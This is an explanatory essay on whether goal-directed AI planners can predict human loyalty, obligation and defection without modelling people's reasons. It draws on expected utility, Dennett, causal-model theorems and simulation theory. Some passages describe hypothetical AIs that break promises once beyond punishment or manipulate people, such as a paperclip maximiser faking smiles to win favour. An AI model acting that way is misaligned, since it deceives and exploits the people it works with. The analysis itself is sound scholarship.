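# Instrumental and Understanding-Based Models of People in Goal-Directed AI

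## What it means for a planner to model people only as means

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses its actions by predicting their outcomes and ranking those outcomes by how well they meet a goal. Chess programs and the software that routes delivery vans are both planners. Outside games, most plans depend on whether people turn up, pay, deliver or change their minds. A planner therefore needs an agent model, which is whatever it uses to predict what another agent will do. The model may be a table of past frequencies, a neural network, or an explicit account of what somebody believes and wants.

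People have the same need and meet it with what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to predict, explain or influence what they do. The term comes from a 1978 paper by Premack and Woodruff, and AI researchers have since applied it to machines.

Some planners have goals in which people matter only for what they bring about. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that treats people as machines to be operated. Another is a purchasing system that minimises costs. Its goal doesn't include suppliers' welfare, but it still has to predict which suppliers will keep a costly promise and which will break it. How well such a system can predict this is an open question.

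### The formula and a warehouse

The standard description of a planner fits on one line:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here *a* is an action and *o* an outcome. P(o | a) is the probability the planner assigns to the outcome if it takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's value under the planner's goal. For each action, the planner multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results to get what economists call the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

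Suppose that such a system runs a warehouse, and that U is only the month's profit in thousands of dollars. The warehouse buys all its packaging from one small firm. Shortly before the busiest month, the planner compares keeping the current price with demanding a discount. At the current price, the profit is 100 if the packaging arrives and −200 if it does not. The planner puts the chance of non-delivery at 2 percent, so the expected utility is 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 200 = 94. With the discount, the profit rises to 110 if the supplier accepts and delivers. From its records of other suppliers, the planner estimates that 3 percent stop delivering after such a demand. The expected utility is then 0.97 × 110 − 0.03 × 200 = 100.7, so the planner demands the discount.

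Now suppose that the firm's owner delivered at a loss through last winter's floods and would take the demand as a betrayal, so the true chance that she stops delivering is 10 percent. The same sum then comes to 79, and the demand is a mistake, because the break-even chance is a little over 5 percent. Her feelings matter to the decision even though they aren't part of U, because they change the chance that she stops delivering. Misjudging that chance lowers the planner's expected U by 15.

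Engineers often build goal-directed systems without writing down any P. They train a policy, a rule that leads straight from situations and goals to actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an outsider can still reconstruct how the environment behaves from an agent's choices alone, provided that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The reconstruction gets more accurate as the goals get deeper, that is, as they require more steps of planning. For goals of depth *n*, the error is of the order of 1/√n, so making the goals four times as deep roughly halves it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and to less general agents.

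The theorem implies only that a warehouse system that handles many kinds of multi-step task well contains a model of its environment, P, including any supplier reactions those tasks depend on. That model can accurately predict that one supplier in ten will stop delivering after a price demand without representing why suppliers stop.

### Three readings of "only as means"

The complaint that this planner models people only as means may be about its goal, its predictions, or how it relates to them. These are separate complaints, and treating them as one causes a lot of confusion.

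On the value reading, people's interests are absent from U. The warehouse planner values the packaging firm only instrumentally, for the packaging it supplies. If exhaustion on the night shift leads to misdirected parcels, the misdirected parcels lower U, but the exhaustion itself does not. In an essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is the paperclip maximiser), Joe Carlsmith writes that nice agents, unlike this planner, give the preferences of others some weight of their own. For a nice agent, the fact that a creature does not want to die is a reason against killing it, apart from any consequences of its death.

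The representation reading concerns P instead. It applies when the planner's predictions capture regularities in people's behaviour but not their reasons. A behaviour-only model maps situations to actions. For example, it predicts that small suppliers who face a demand of this kind stop delivering in 3 percent of cases. A mental-state model represents beliefs, desires and reasons as causes of what people do. For example, it represents the owner as believing that the warehouse owes her something for last winter, so it predicts that she will take the demand as a refusal to acknowledge this.

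We can tell from U whether the value reading applies, but not whether the representation reading does. The formula uses P(o | a) in the same way wherever the number comes from. Even the philosopher Daniel Dennett's imagined Martians, who predict people from physics alone, could supply it. Two warehouse planners with the same profit goal may therefore have completely different agent models, one recording how often suppliers act in certain ways and the other representing the owner's grievances in detail.

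A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that simple prediction treats partners' changing behaviour as noise. It proposes pairing the learned model of the environment with an explicit model of the other agents, so that the system can anticipate how they will act and why. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines "understanding" more broadly. An agent understands another if it adequately takes into account predictions of the other's behaviour, or factors behind that behaviour such as beliefs and preferences. This includes strategies that evolution has adapted to others' habits without any deliberate reasoning. The definition is reasonable for engineering, but under it both warehouse planners might count as understanding the supplier.

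On the stance reading, the planner never treats itself as answerable to anyone. Most people usually take a participant stance towards each other, which means they treat the other as someone they owe things to and can thank, blame or resent. A planner outside that stance may decide not to cancel a staff holiday because it predicts that the staff would resent it and work slowly, but it does not take the resentment as a complaint that calls for an answer. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts this lack of answerability in an AI that is indifferent to human preferences. Such an AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake, and it would have no practical reason to keep its word once it was too powerful for anyone to punish.

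A planner can value people for their own sake and still take an instrumental stance toward them. Suppose the engineers add a second term to U for the welfare of the staff. The staff's interests now count for their own sake, but the planner keeps a promise to them only as long as breaking it would lower the total. Carlsmith similarly observes that a simple version of utilitarianism, on which the right act is whatever produces the most welfare, would in theory lead a powerful enough agent to use the atoms of existing people for something that produces pleasure more efficiently. The agent's only goal is welfare, and no particular person has a claim against that goal.

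### Kant's principle is a different question

The word "means" raises a moral debate. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Humanity, from 1785, requires us to treat humanity "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" leaves room for people to use one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* notes, waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get food, and this is usually fine. Kant's own example of a violation is the false promise, in which a borrower who doesn't intend to repay uses the lender in a way the lender could not possibly agree to.

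A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan gets the money only if the lender believes the promise and lends because of it. So one of the standard examples of treating a person merely as a means requires the borrower to have a rather good model of the lender's mental states. A turnstile wrongs no one, even though it has no model of why people want to get through.

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, turned the principle into a test that a computer can run, and the test's components confirm the separation. Their models contain actions, background conditions, consequences, goals, the causal links among these, and a list of whom each action or consequence affects, for better or worse. Someone counts as a means if the action causes something that affects them and is needed for one of the goals. (A stricter version counts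 everyone affected by a direct consequence of the action.) Someone counts as an end if at least one goal affects them for the better and none affects them for the worse. An action is permissible if everyone who is a means is also an end.

Suppose that the warehouse planner orders compulsory overtime to clear a backlog. The staff are means, because the overtime affects them and the backlog would remain without it. They are not ends, because clearing the backlog does nothing for them, so the test forbids the order. If a bonus for the staff is also a genuine goal of the action, the test permits it. The calculation does not include why the staff put up with overtime or what would make them quit. A planner could pass the test with a crude picture of its staff or fail it with an excellent one, because how well it predicts their behaviour has no bearing on whether it may use them this way.

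### Obligation, loyalty and defection

People are hardest to predict from their payoffs when they act against their own interests, most clearly when they meet an obligation. An obligation is a demand that a person accepts as binding whether or not meeting it benefits them. The owner of the packaging firm has agreed to a price for the year, and when her costs rise in the spring, she still delivers at that price because she agreed to it. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that nearly everyone follows norms in this spirit. They take pride in following them and spend their own resources on punishing people who don't, whereas a purely transactional person would keep looking for profitable exceptions. Byrnes informally guesses that the share is around 99 percent, but the contrast between these two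 kinds of people doesn't depend on the figure.

Loyalty means sticking with a particular person, group or cause when leaving would benefit you more. A forklift driver who turns down higher wages at the warehouse across the road is loyal in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* defines it more narrowly, as a disposition to persist in an attachment that the person values for its own sake, despite possible sacrifice. Its test is conduct more than strength of feeling. On its account, loyalty doesn't always involve a rival. A friend who gets up at two in the morning to fetch someone whose car has broken down is loyal, even though no other person or cause is competing for their help.

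A driver who stays out of habit is loyal on the broad definition but not on the encyclopedia's narrower one, because she does not value the attachment for its own sake. A planner that needs forklift drivers in December has to predict that she will stay, whatever the cause. The difference matters for the argument below because, on the narrow definition, loyalty depends on a person's reasons simply by what the word means, and we cannot infer from that alone how hard it is to predict whether someone will stay.

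Defection is breaking off cooperation or allegiance on which others were relying. A supplier who stops delivering in the busiest month defects, but a company that never bid for the contract doesn't. Game theorists use the word more loosely. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each face two years. Either can inform on the other, which takes one year off the informer's sentence and adds two to the other's. If both stay silent, they serve two years each. If both inform, they serve three each. If only one informs, that prisoner serves one year and the silent one serves four. Informing saves a prisoner one year whatever the other does, yet if both inform, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. Game theorists call informing "defecting" even when the prisoners are strangers who had no understanding to break.

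### The argument in premises

The suspicion that an indifferent planner must be blind to loyalty and obligation is easier to find as an intuition than as an argument. A reconstruction would run like this:

1. The planner values people instrumentally: they count in U only through their effects.
2. A planner that values people instrumentally represents them without their reasons.
3. Whether people stay loyal, meet an obligation or defect turns on their reasons.
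4. So the planner will mispredict loyalty, obligation and defection.

Premise 1 only specifies which planner is under discussion. Premise 3 is plausible if it means that reasons are among the causes of such behaviour. But the conclusion requires the stronger claim that nobody can predict the behaviour well without representing the reasons, which is doubtful as a general rule. A planner can instead use observable facts that accompany the reasons. If drivers with long service and a considerate foreman nearly always stay, it can predict that they will stay without representing why. Dafoe and colleagues discuss an even simpler case, the strategy tit-for-tat for repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It deters defection and can restore cooperation after a mistake, without representing anyone's mind. However, it responds only after a defection,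 whereas the warehouse planner would benefit from advance warning.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) warns against assuming that an agent which cooperates in the 95 percent of situations where cooperation serves its interests will also cooperate in the remaining 5 percent. A planner that learns about people only from records of their behaviour faces the same problem. As long as keeping an agreement pays, a supplier who feels bound by it and a supplier who merely calculates behave alike, and no amount of data from that period can distinguish them. The planner therefore has little basis for predicting what either supplier will do when keeping the agreement stops paying, which is when the prediction matters most.

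The step from premise 1 to premise 2 is the most disputed. The opposing view is that knowing what people care about is useful to any planner, even one that doesn't care about it too. An indifferent planner's goal doesn't include people's interests, but indifference gives it no reason to ignore those interests when predicting what people will do.

Byrnes defends this view by describing a person with no innate social drives who sees Ahmed standing in a queue. The observer learns what Ahmed wants and believes, that a few minutes' wait ends in ice cream, and that nobody minds. Knowing this doesn't make the observer care about Ahmed, or want to join the queue unless they already like ice cream. Hunters and soldiers likewise apply theory of mind to the animals or people they are about to kill. Byrnes expects that future AIs that get their abilities from reinforcement learning, without imitating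 human text, will by default treat people as a resource to exploit, like any other complex mechanism. Byrnes therefore accepts the value reading of such systems and rejects the representation reading.

The warehouse example also supports this. Correcting the estimate from 3 to 10 percent would have saved the planner 15, measured in profit alone, so a planner with a profit goal has reason to use whatever improves P. Dafoe and colleagues' argument suggests that modelling people's reasons often would. They argue that it is enough in principle to know another agent's strategy, meaning how it would respond to each thing that others might do, but that inferring this from behaviour alone is generally implausible. In most games there are too many possible strategies to compute, nobody can observe a strategy directly, and people have incentives to misrepresent theirs. Agents therefore often do well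 to model the causes of behaviour, such as preferences, private information and beliefs about other people's beliefs.

Premise 2 is therefore false as a universal statement, since the false promiser and the soldier are both counterexamples. A weaker version survives, on which planners of this kind *tend* to leave out people's reasons or get them wrong. The usefulness of modeling those reasons does not refute this version by itself, because detailed models of individuals require data and computation. A warehouse that takes on two thousand temporary workers every December may do perfectly well with a turnover rate, and a planner trained only on such cases might apply the turnover rate to its only packaging supplier. Soldiers can also draw on their own loyalties and obligations when they guess at the enemy's, so their success is weak evidence about a system that has none.

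## Predicting behaviour and knowing the reasons for it

The case against the indifferent planner depends partly on the claim that nobody can predict loyalty, obligation or defection well without representing people's reasons. Daniel Dennett's work on belief is a good test of that claim. He held that beliefs and desires are objectively present in people's behaviour, but that a powerful enough physicist could predict the behaviour without mentioning them.

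*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three stances for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the thing consists of and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, however, its design is no longer a guide and the predictor has to return to physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

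A planner that models people's mental states uses Dennett's intentional stance. A planner that models only their behaviour uses none of his three stances (physical, design and intentional), because a table of how often people acted in certain ways involves no physics, design or reasons.

Dennett holds that anything is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity. With people, the stance lets us predict things that we had no other practical way of finding out. We can't use it to predict a stock trader's exact orders, but we can use it to be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. It gives us no such advantage with the lectern in Dennett's lecture room, which might otherwise seem to count as a believer. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay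 there, and this would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

### The Martians

Dennett reports an objection from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a cloud of subatomic particles, and they calculate days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape that gives the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to treat anyone as believing or wanting anything. It seems to follow that we are believers only to observers with our limitations.

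Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone and every vibration of the broker's vocal cords as the broker orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other finger movements and vibrations, even those of a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who thinks only one exact object could serve as a spark plug has not understood the engine.

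In the second case, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen and ask whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracing an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. To a Martian without the intentional stance, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

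However, both contestants predict the car and the wine, and only the Martian would have known if the phone call had been a hoax. The example shows that the Earthling can predict a great deal from very little information, and the stockbroker case shows that the Earthling can group events that have nothing physical in common. Neither shows that the Martian gets anything wrong, so neither supports the argument that the planner will *mispredict* loyalty and defection.

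Dennett also admits that the story has a serious flaw. A Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling already treats its rival as someone who believes the prediction and wants to win. Having seen this pattern in one Earthling, it could hardly miss it in the others. Dennett suggests repairing the story by having the Earthling learn Martian and compete in disguise. But he concludes that the Martians cannot lack the concepts of belief and desire altogether, because if they observe, theorise and communicate, they see themselves as having beliefs and desires. A member of the audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could still treat its rival as a physical system and calculate what it would say. Dennett agreed but replied that the Martian would then be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the relevant events kept producing true sentences about them.

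### What the intentional stance saves

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the idea of a missed pattern more exact. Data contain a pattern, whether or not anyone notices it, if some description of them is shorter than a complete list of their elements. For example, a picture might have 900 dots, with groups of ten black dots alternating with groups of ten white ones. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and then the exceptions takes far fewer, unless there are so many exceptions that listing them removes the saving.

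The intentional stance greatly compresses the information needed to predict behaviour. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at them, but nobody could do it by tracing light from the brick to the eye and neurotransmitters from there to the muscles. Dennett accepts that physical predictions take precedence over intentional ones wherever the two conflict, but physical predictions usually require too much computation to be practical.

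No planner that anyone will build can do that much computation, so the Martians are a poor guide to whether a warehouse system can predict people without modelling their reasons. A real planner has to summarise people, and their reasons are one very good summary, though a cruder one may be good enough for the decisions it has to make.

Reasons also have a weakness as a summary, because two mental-state models with equally good records can disagree in the case that matters most. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella slightly differently. Each predicts her behaviour well over the long run and treats the misses as noise. They may still disagree about whether she will kill herself, and even the outcome need not show whose interpretation was better, since the observer who was wrong can treat it as one more miss.

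Dennett still regards both patterns as real. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical, arguing in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse heading for cheese in a maze may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its route fits all three descriptions. On their view, a measurement captures how well a formal model fits the mouse. That may be too pessimistic for a planner, because it can change the maze. If it swaps the cheese for bread, the descriptions no longer all predict the same behaviour.

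### Prediction and intervention

Statisticians and computer scientists call such a change an intervention. A planner intervenes all the time because it uses its predictions to choose what to do. An accurate record of how people have behaved may not predict how they will behave once the planner acts.

Here is an invented example. A supplier delivers on time 95 percent of the time under a contract with a penalty clause. There are two possible explanations. If the supplier is punctual for fear of the penalty, its punctuality will fall to 60 percent without the clause. If it is punctual because it keeps its word, it will stay at 95 percent. A late delivery costs the planner 100, and the clause costs it 2 per delivery in legal and administrative work. The expected costs per delivery are:

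| | Supplier fears the penalty | Supplier keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the clause | 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 | 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 7 |
| Drop the clause | 0.40 × 100 = 40 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |

Let *p* be the probability that the supplier keeps its word. Dropping the clause costs 5*p* + 40(1 − *p*) on average, and it pays only if this is less than 7:

$$5p + 40(1-p) < 7 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{33}{35} \approx 0.94$$

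The planner therefore needs to be about 94 percent sure that the supplier would stay punctual without the clause before removing it. The delivery record doesn't favour either explanation, because under both, each delivery has a 0.95 probability of being on time. A behaviour-only model that has learned this rate is as accurate as the record allows while the clause is in force. If the planner assumes the same rate for a contract without the clause, it expects to save 2 per delivery but may lose 33.

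Records of other suppliers can also mislead the planner. Suppose firms with no penalty clause also deliver on time in 95 percent of cases, perhaps because their customers waived the clause only for firms they already trusted. This figure is the probability that a supplier *without* a clause is on time, which causal researchers write as P(on time | no clause). The planner needs the probability that this supplier will be on time if the planner *removes* its clause, written as P(on time | do(no clause)).

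The planner could drop the clause for a while and observe the deliveries. Starting from *p* = 0.5, seven punctual deliveries in a row would raise *p* past the threshold, and a late first delivery would cut it to about 0.11. A behaviour-only model can learn the answer this way without representing fear or honesty. But the first trial alone adds 15.5 to the expected cost, and some trials can't be repeated. For example, a planner may be able to test only once whether its only packaging supplier would walk out over a price demand.

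Dennett's Martians would not have this problem, because physics covers the supplier's behaviour with or without the clause. The problem comes from learning surface regularities without knowing what produces them. Knowing people's reasons is one way to avoid it, and an example from Dennett shows why this works so well. A restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. Whether the sign draws a crowd in New York or Tokyo depends much more on whether passers-by can read it than on its colour or typeface. Someone who considers what passers-by will believe can tell which changes to the sign will matter before anyone tries them. Likewise, a planner that knows its supplier fears the penalty can predict that the clause will stop working if the supplier hears that nobody enforces it.

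A record of an AI's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how far an observer can predict an AI from its past behaviour if it acts on a causal model of the world that the observer cannot see. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows their effects precisely. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit the whole record equally well. Under one, the AI expects an average score of 0.2 from the first treatment and 0.8 from the second. Under the other, it expects 0.8 from the first and 0.4 from the second. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

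For interventions that fix a variable at some value, Bellot and colleagues also prove an exact condition under which the record lets an observer rule out at least one choice. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if that value was already common in the record. A planner that predicts people is in the observer's position, but its task is harder because people may not be optimising anything. Its record helps with a new contract to the extent that it already contains similar contracts.

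### What competence requires

Perhaps any planner that intervenes well must have causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision to maximise a utility that the experimenter knows.

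The assumptions are demanding:

- The decision does not itself change any part of the environment on which the utility depends.
- The best decision depends on how the environment's variables are distributed. Otherwise one fixed habit would always do.
- The agent decides well after every "local" intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the other variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions. It knows what has changed but has no chance to practise.

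In almost all environments of this kind, we can recover the entire causal network upstream of the utility from the agent's optimal decisions, including relations among variables that the agent never observes. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, we can recover only an approximate network. Its error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good decisions after any such change. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep control of the utility through all sorts of disturbances, an agent must know how the utility's direct causes affect it, how their causes affect them, and so on.

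The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that a warehouse system can hold spare packaging at a cost of 4, which averts the loss of 100 if a delivery is late. Holding stock has no effect on the supplier. An outsider sets up a lottery to discover what the system has learned about deliveries without a penalty clause. With probability *q* the clause is removed, and otherwise a courier guarantees that the packaging arrives on time. If ℓ is the probability of lateness without the clause, the system should hold stock once 100 × *q* × ℓ exceeds 4. The outsider raises *q* from zero and the system switches to holding stock at *q* = 0.1, so ℓ must be 0.4. In a second lottery, which leaves the clause in force, the system switches at *q* = 0.8, so the probability of lateness with the clause is 0.05. The two probabilities differ, so the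 clause affects punctuality. The full proof recovers the rest of the network in the same way, working backwards from the utility.

A planner that drops a clause violates the first assumption, because its decision changes what the supplier does. Nearly all dealings with people violate it in the same way. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) mentions an autonomous car that affects how other drivers behave by moving through traffic. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that the result still holds when the agent's actions affect its environment, and demonstrates its method in settings with several agents.

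*General agents contain world models*, the 2025 theorem that an outsider can reconstruct an environment from an agent's choices, concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, whereas Richens and Everitt's concerns changes to the environment itself. The environment has finitely many states, the probabilities of moving between them stay constant, and the agent can get from any state to any other. For every goal with up to *n* successive steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The outsider can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition with an error of at most

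$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

This proof also relies on a switch. Suppose a supplier stops delivering after one price demand in ten. The outsider offers the agent a choice of two goals, both of which involve making the demand 100 times, starting from the same state each time. The first goal is to have the supplier stop at most *r* times, and the second is to have it stop more than *r* times. When *r* is small, the second goal is easier to achieve. A competent agent switches to the first as *r* rises past about 10, and the outsider can infer the probability that the supplier stops from the value of *r* at which the agent switches.

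The set-up is unrealistic for a real supplier because it requires the agent to be able to return to the original state after every demand. A supplier who has felt betrayed may never trust the buyer again. The assumption would then fail for the events that the planner most needs to foresee.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. Suppose an agent achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 steps. For a transition with a probability of 0.95, the bound on the error is about 0.03. For a supplier that defects with a probability of 0.02, the bound is about 0.021, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy the guarantee. *General agents contain world models* notes that such agents need not learn improbable transitions. It also proves that an agent whose goals all end with its next action need not learn the probabilities at all. For example, a system that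 only picks the supplier least likely to defect tomorrow can do so from a ranking.

Even an agent that meets every assumption of the 2025 theorem may lack the causal knowledge that an intervention requires. Suppose that grumbling and slow work always appear together in the warehouse. A planner given a new goal can use the pair as a warning sign without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know this if the manager bans grumbling. *General agents contain world models* states more generally that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

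### Whether the learned variables are beliefs and desires

Neither theorem mentions mental states. In the example of the spare packaging, the outsider learns that removing the clause raises lateness from 5 to 40 percent, without learning anything about fear. A system with this causal information will handle the clause correctly using a behaviour-only model, much as an outside observer can record which rules people follow without accepting any of them. Behaviour-only models can be causal, so the need to intervene doesn't by itself require a planner to represent reasons.

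Richens and Everitt write that there is no robust control without "understanding", but they define understanding as having learned a causal model of the system. They contrast this with systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins accurately but has not improved biologists' grasp of how proteins fold. A planner could meet their definition with variables that no psychologist would recognise. *General agents contain world models* is more cautious, and makes no claim about whether the agent plans with the model or what the agent knows.

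The case for mental-state models gets stronger when the changes affect beliefs directly. Suppose a lawyer reveals that the buyer never enforces its penalties. A supplier who delivered on time out of fear then slackens, although the penalty clause is still in the contract. Or suppose the clause lapses and nobody tells the supplier, who keeps delivering on time. To handle all such cases, a planner needs information that tracks what the supplier believes about the penalty, which may differ from what the contract says. Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees that the planner has this information if the supplier's belief is one of the variables upstream of the utility and the planner makes good decisions after every local intervention on that belief.

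But the theorem applies only after someone has put the belief into the network. The planner might instead keep a list of observable conditions, such as who told the supplier what and when. The list works just as well for a handful of conditions, but it becomes unmanageable as the number of ways to learn or forget about a penalty grows. A single variable that stands for "expects a fine" then saves a great deal of work. Dennett's point about economy therefore gives a planner with limited memory and varied dealings with people a strong reason, which the theorems don't, to acquire something that plays the role of a belief. For Dennett, playing that role is enough to make it a representation, because only an internal feature's role in regulating behaviour could make it one.

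This holds whether or not the planner cares about anyone, because Richens and Everitt's theorem covers everything upstream of the utility. By definition, that includes every person the planner values instrumentally.

However, the theorem shows only that if a planner copes with the changes, it has the causal model. Richens and Everitt stress that an incentive to learn such a model doesn't guarantee learning it, because the training data may not distinguish the right model from a wrong one. The supplier's record under the penalty clause has this limitation, so no method of training on that record alone can produce a planner that reliably makes the right decision about dropping the clause. The planner also needs trials or knowledge of people from another source.

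## Understanding another mind by using one's own

A human buyer can draw on more than a supplier's delivery record. Even someone who has never pressed a small firm for a discount can imagine keeping a customer supplied through a flood, at a loss, and then getting a letter that demands a lower price. The buyer knows something about suppliers because both are human. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how this works, and their answers bear on whether an AI planner, which is built differently, could do something similar.

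### Theory or simulation

According to theory-theory, we predict people by applying general knowledge about minds, most of which we couldn't put into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example of a law this knowledge might contain: if someone wants an outcome and believes that an action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, they will decide to take that action. Anyone who knows this law, and knows that you want strawberries and think there are some in the kitchen, can infer that you will go to the kitchen.

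Simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman soon defended, doesn't rely on the law. Suppose Frank wants coffee and believes the Central Café sells it. To predict what he will do, we imagine wanting and believing the same things and let our own decision-making run on these pretend inputs. It produces a pretend decision to go to the café, which we don't act on, and we expect Frank to make the real one. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave. An engineer can calculate this from aerodynamics or build a model and test it. When we simulate a person, our own mind serves as the model, so we don't have to build one.

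The main attraction of simulation is that the brain has less to store. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a brain would store a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in. He compares the brain to software that compresses video by treating each frame as a copy of the last and recording only the changes. By default, he thinks, we explain other people's actions by the same facts that guide our own, and make corrections only where this fails. For example, we say that a woman stepped aside because there was a puddle, and switch to "because she believed there was a puddle" only when we have some reason to avoid the simpler explanation. Simulation also explains why people commonly make the mistake of assuming that others know what they know. They would do this if they ran the simulation without first removing their own knowledge.

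Theory-theory better explains how we predict people whose desires are very unlike ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to recreate in ourselves a desire we find irrational or immoral, yet we often predict people who have such desires, seemingly by using general information about people, cultures or mental illness. Dennett went further in 1987 and argued that simulation is itself a form of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have someone else's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that we need a theory to predict a bridge because nothing in us works like one, whereas our reasoning works enough like another person's that we can use it to simulate theirs.

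This reply defends simulation as a way for people to understand each other, but it makes simulation much less useful to a machine that works differently. Suppose the warehouse planner tries to simulate the owner of the packaging firm by applying its own decision process, which picks whatever earns the most, to her situation. Delivering at the agreed price will lose her $3,000 this month, and breaking the agreement will cost her nothing. The planner predicts that she will stop delivering, as it would for any supplier in her position, but she delivers because she agreed to. The planner could correct its prediction by assuming that keeping her word is worth $5,000 to her. However, its own decision process has no such term, so it would have to learn that figure from evidence about people, and it would then be using a theory of them.

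Many philosophers now defend a mixture of simulation and theory. Heal argues that we simulate where one thought follows intelligibly from another, and otherwise use theory, for instance to predict how lack of sleep will affect someone's temper. Kristin Andrews doubts that people do much of either. She argues that they usually rely on stereotypes and social scripts, and think about mental states only in unusual cases. If she is right, everyday human prediction has much in common with a behaviour-only model. But the decisions that matter most to the warehouse, such as whether to risk its only packaging supplier, may well involve the unusual cases.

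### Empathy, sympathy and the paperclip maximiser

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, distinguishes empathy from sympathy, though people often call both "empathy". He uses that word only for predicting another person by putting our own brain into a similar state and seeing what follows. Sympathy is being moved by the result, as when we smile because a friend smiles or wince because a friend is hurt.

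In Yudkowsky's view, humans need empathy because nobody could work out something as complicated as a brain from scratch in one lifetime, the way we might work out a car. We can understand other people only because our own brains are similar to theirs. Sympathy was then a short evolutionary step, because the machinery for mirroring other people already existed. An animal that winces when its allies wince will avoid angering them in many situations, including ones for which it could not have evolved a specific response in advance.

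Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser does not need to use its own mind to understand a person's. A computer can move memory and processing power between tasks, so it has no reason to disturb its own state to predict somebody. It can build a separate model of the person, using different algorithms if they work better, and treat the model as one more hypothesis about the world. As long as it depends on people to get its paperclips, it predicts their reactions and does whatever will make them favour it later, which might include displaying a smile. Yudkowsky suggests that we can imagine how such a system sees us by picturing ourselves as a useful machine with levers. Some levers produce coins and others might fire a bullet, and they have to be pulled in the right order because the machine has a lasting internal state.

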